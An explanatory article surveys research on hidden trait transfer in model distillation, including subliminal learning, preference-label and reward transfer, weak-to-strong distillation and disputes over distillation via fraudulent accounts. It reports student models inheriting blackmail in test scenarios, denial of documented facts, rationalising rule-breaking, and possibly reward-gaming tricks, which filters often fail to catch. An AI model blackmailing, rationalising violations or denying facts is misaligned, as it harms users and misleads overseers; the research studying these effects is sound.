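In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although cats never appeared in the data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in two smaller open models.

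Scientific American reported that the effect appeared only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two versions of one base model. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that traces of the trait had survived the filtering. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged the possibility but maintained that the effect occurred without such traces. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect instead to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If so, full fine-tuning may pass on less of the trait.

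Traits can also pass between models that started from different parameters, and filtering the training data often fails to stop them. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on answers to 10,000 prompts from an open dataset. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When the student was trained on the dataset's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, it showed neither trait. Dropping the roughly 5% of prompts that led to role-play hardly changed the blackmail rate, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to them with the original ones removed the behaviour.

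Conmy repeated this across model families in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. Gemma 4 31B resorted to blackmail in nearly every run of a similar scenario, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super did so in about 5%. After Nemotron copied Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, it resorted to blackmail in 26% of runs. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers with a Qwen model's cut it to 9%.

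Another of Conmy's teachers, Qwen3.5-9B, often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A small Llama model denied about 1% of these facts before training and about 35% after copying Qwen's answers to general prompts, even though a filter had removed the four answers out of 20,000 that it flagged as sensitive for China. Deleting bad answers didn't work in either experiment, but adding better ones did. Here, adding 660 questions about China, with answers from a more honest model, brought the rate down to about 5%.

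This kind of transfer doesn't always happen. A Qwen base model that copied Gemma's answers almost never resorted to blackmail. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the company CTGT, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on China-sensitive questions than on matched ones, but its students were no more censored than their starting model. The narrow subject of the training text may explain why, although the models also differed from Conmy's.

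A trait is harder to find when you don't know which one to look for. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda introduce a method that identified a deliberately planted trait without being told what it was. They tested it on datasets that they also had in clean form, but a developer may not have a clean version.

Copying a teacher can also make the student lose skill it already had. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models became less capable after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although both are stronger models.

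### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means finding plausible justifications for a choice made on other grounds. In November 2026, Koghuashvili's *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* showed experimentally that a student can learn it by imitation. The teacher, based on Qwen3.5-9B, had learned in earlier training to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes, and it sometimes rationalised its choices.

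Six students, all starting as the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, copied a teacher's reasoning and final answers. Three copied the gambling teacher, and three copied the ordinary model as a control. Within each group, the students learned from different data:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed;
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option;
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

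Students of the gambling teacher learned to rationalise breaking the rule. This could happen even when no answer in the training data broke a rule, so a filter for violations would have found nothing to remove. The habit also passed to Gemma 4 12B and to a Llama-based model, so the student doesn't have to be from the teacher's model family. But every student copied written reasoning, and the experiment didn't test whether a judge's verdicts would have the same effect.

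### Can a verdict pass on a trait?

A verdict on which of two answers is better carries at most one bit of information, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question, whereas a copied answer can carry hundreds of bits (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*). Predictable verdicts carry even less. If a rollout has a 5% chance of winning, its verdict carries 0.29 bits on average.

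Repeated comparisons can still pass on a bias. Suppose friendly and formal letters are equally good, but friendly ones beat the teacher's letter 52% of the time and formal ones 48%. Nobody would notice this in ten comparisons, but over 10,000 of each kind, friendly letters would win about 400 more, almost six times the standard deviation expected from chance. Unlike random errors, this preference pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. If the two kinds start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy writes friendly letters 1.5 times as often as formal ones. Without a KL penalty, it writes only friendly ones.

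Magistrali and colleagues tested whether preference labels can pass on a trait unrelated to the text. Qwen2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A copy of the same model, told to love one animal, served as the judge. The researchers scored each sequence by how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to it. They then trained the student with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring sequence to the lowest-scoring one.

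The table shows how many points the student's preference for the animal moved compared with a control student. The first column of results is for students that copied numbers written by a biased teacher, as in Cloud et al.

| Animal | Copied numbers | Preference labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.5 | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +1.4 | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +4.6 | +0.3 | −1.1 |

Labels therefore had about as much effect as copied text for cats, more for lions and almost none for pandas. A second round of DPO narrowed the gap between normal and reversed labels for all three animals.

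The researchers computed these labels from the judge's internal probabilities and subtracted its ordinary preferences to isolate the bias. The results were weak and inconsistent when the judge instead wrote its choice between two sequences. In that test, the researchers compared a student trained on the judge's choices with one trained on the reversed choices. If the trait had passed on, the first student would have shown the stronger preference for the animal on more than 50% of test questions. When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had also been fine-tuned to love the animal, they were 2%, 84% and 62%.

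*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested rewards with GRPO. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight at a time. Each student's judge was its own starting model with a preference for one animal, and the reward for each list was the log-probability the judge gave it. Each student had a matching copy whose judge preferred a different animal, so the researchers could separate the effect of the animal from everything else the reward taught.

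Of 48 combinations of student, animals, type of list and source of the judge's bias, two failed a preliminary check and 17 showed clear transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animals that students named in sampled answers shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested, and chance could explain those shifts.

A formula for a single training step helps explain why transfer was so irregular. If *B* is the student's preference for the animal, then approximately

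$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

Here η is the learning rate, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout *i*, and $k_i$ is how much the preference rises when that rollout becomes more likely. The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and numbers of a certain size. Such a bias reaches the student only if the favoured lists tend to have a high *k*, because otherwise the terms cancel out.

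That match depends on the two models' internal details. Kim and Choi found no clear transfer in any combination with judges from the other model family, or in the 16 combinations tested with eight-billion-parameter judges. The first result supports choosing a judge from a different family, although the effect may have been too small to detect. Replacing the scores with their rank order made no detectable difference in the two combinations tested. Win-or-loss verdicts preserve part of that order, so they might also carry a trait, but the experiment didn't test them.

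The same method sometimes passed on less harmless traits. When judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of the 12 combinations showed a clear shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' scores moved at most one percentage point towards the judge's trait.

Both studies used meaningless text to isolate hidden transfer. A judge comparing real letters can reward harsh sentences directly, just as it can reward length, so an open preference is probably the larger risk. Using a judge from another model family removes that risk only if that family doesn't share the preference. In the offline route, the student often trains on the teacher's answers as well as the judge's preferences, so it can pick up traits from both.

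### Training without a stronger teacher

The developer of the leading model has no stronger model to copy or beat. It can instead compare the student's rollouts with one another, which improved the small Qwen student that judged itself. It can also include the student's earlier versions among its opponents. Munos and colleagues' student did better when trained against a blend of its starting model and its current version than against the starting model alone. With either method, though, a student that is also the judge can't correct its own blind spots, as happened with Zhou's self-judging model.

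A developer can also give the teacher better information instead of more parameters. In self-distillation, as *MOPD-Router* (2026) explains, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher sees different context or feedback, such as the worked solutions in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*. Other developers, including DeepSeek with V4, train several specialists from one base model and then combine their skills in a single student. This is expensive because each specialist is as large as the student.

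Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use models smaller than the student instead. Their method, W2S-OPD, builds an artificial teacher from three models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{teacher}} = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{base}}$ comes from the student's starting model, $z^{+}$ from a small model and $z^{-}$ from a weaker small model. The constant α scales the difference between $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$. Suppose the starting model gives equal probability to "14" and "30" as the number of days in the letter's legal deadline. The better small model scores "14" two points higher than "30", and the weaker one scores it half a point higher. With α = 1, the artificial teacher gives "14" a lead of 1.5 points, or a probability of 82%. The student then generates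 its own rollouts and learns from this teacher's probabilities on them.

In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-8B. The better small model was a Qwen3-4B expert trained with reinforcement learning, and the weaker one was the same model before that training. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks:

| Model or method | Mathematics | Programming |
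|---|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B expert | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation from the expert | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD with the expert | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD with ordinary 4B and 0.6B models | 23.0 | 58.8 |

The student overtook the expert in mathematics but not in programming. Most of its gain depended on the expert's earlier reinforcement learning, so the method mainly saves compute by doing that training on a small model. The last row is better evidence that a student can learn from weaker models alone, since both models in it were worse than the student from the start, but the gains were much smaller. All these tasks have checkable answers, so the results don't show whether the method would improve letters.

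The subtraction should also cancel habits that the two small models share, but it would keep whatever the expert learned during reinforcement learning, including any tricks for earning reward.

### Access to the teacher

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, though it called distillation a legitimate method. A White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* made a similar accusation against foreign actors, including China, and described tens of thousands of proxy accounts. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the American campaign extends older accusations of intellectual-property theft, and expects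 export controls and sanctions to target models and algorithms more directly. It is unclear how much distillation helped the accused companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the operations Anthropic reported very mixed, and notes that any untracked use is hard to estimate.

The dispute also concerns the use of models as judges. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, including grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model". Interconnects considers this number quite small, but it exceeds the 120,000 verdicts needed for a training run like Huang and colleagues'. Only some of the exchanges involved grading, however. Losing access during training would matter more for judging, because a developer can store a teacher's reference answers beforehand but needs the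 judge until the last rollout.
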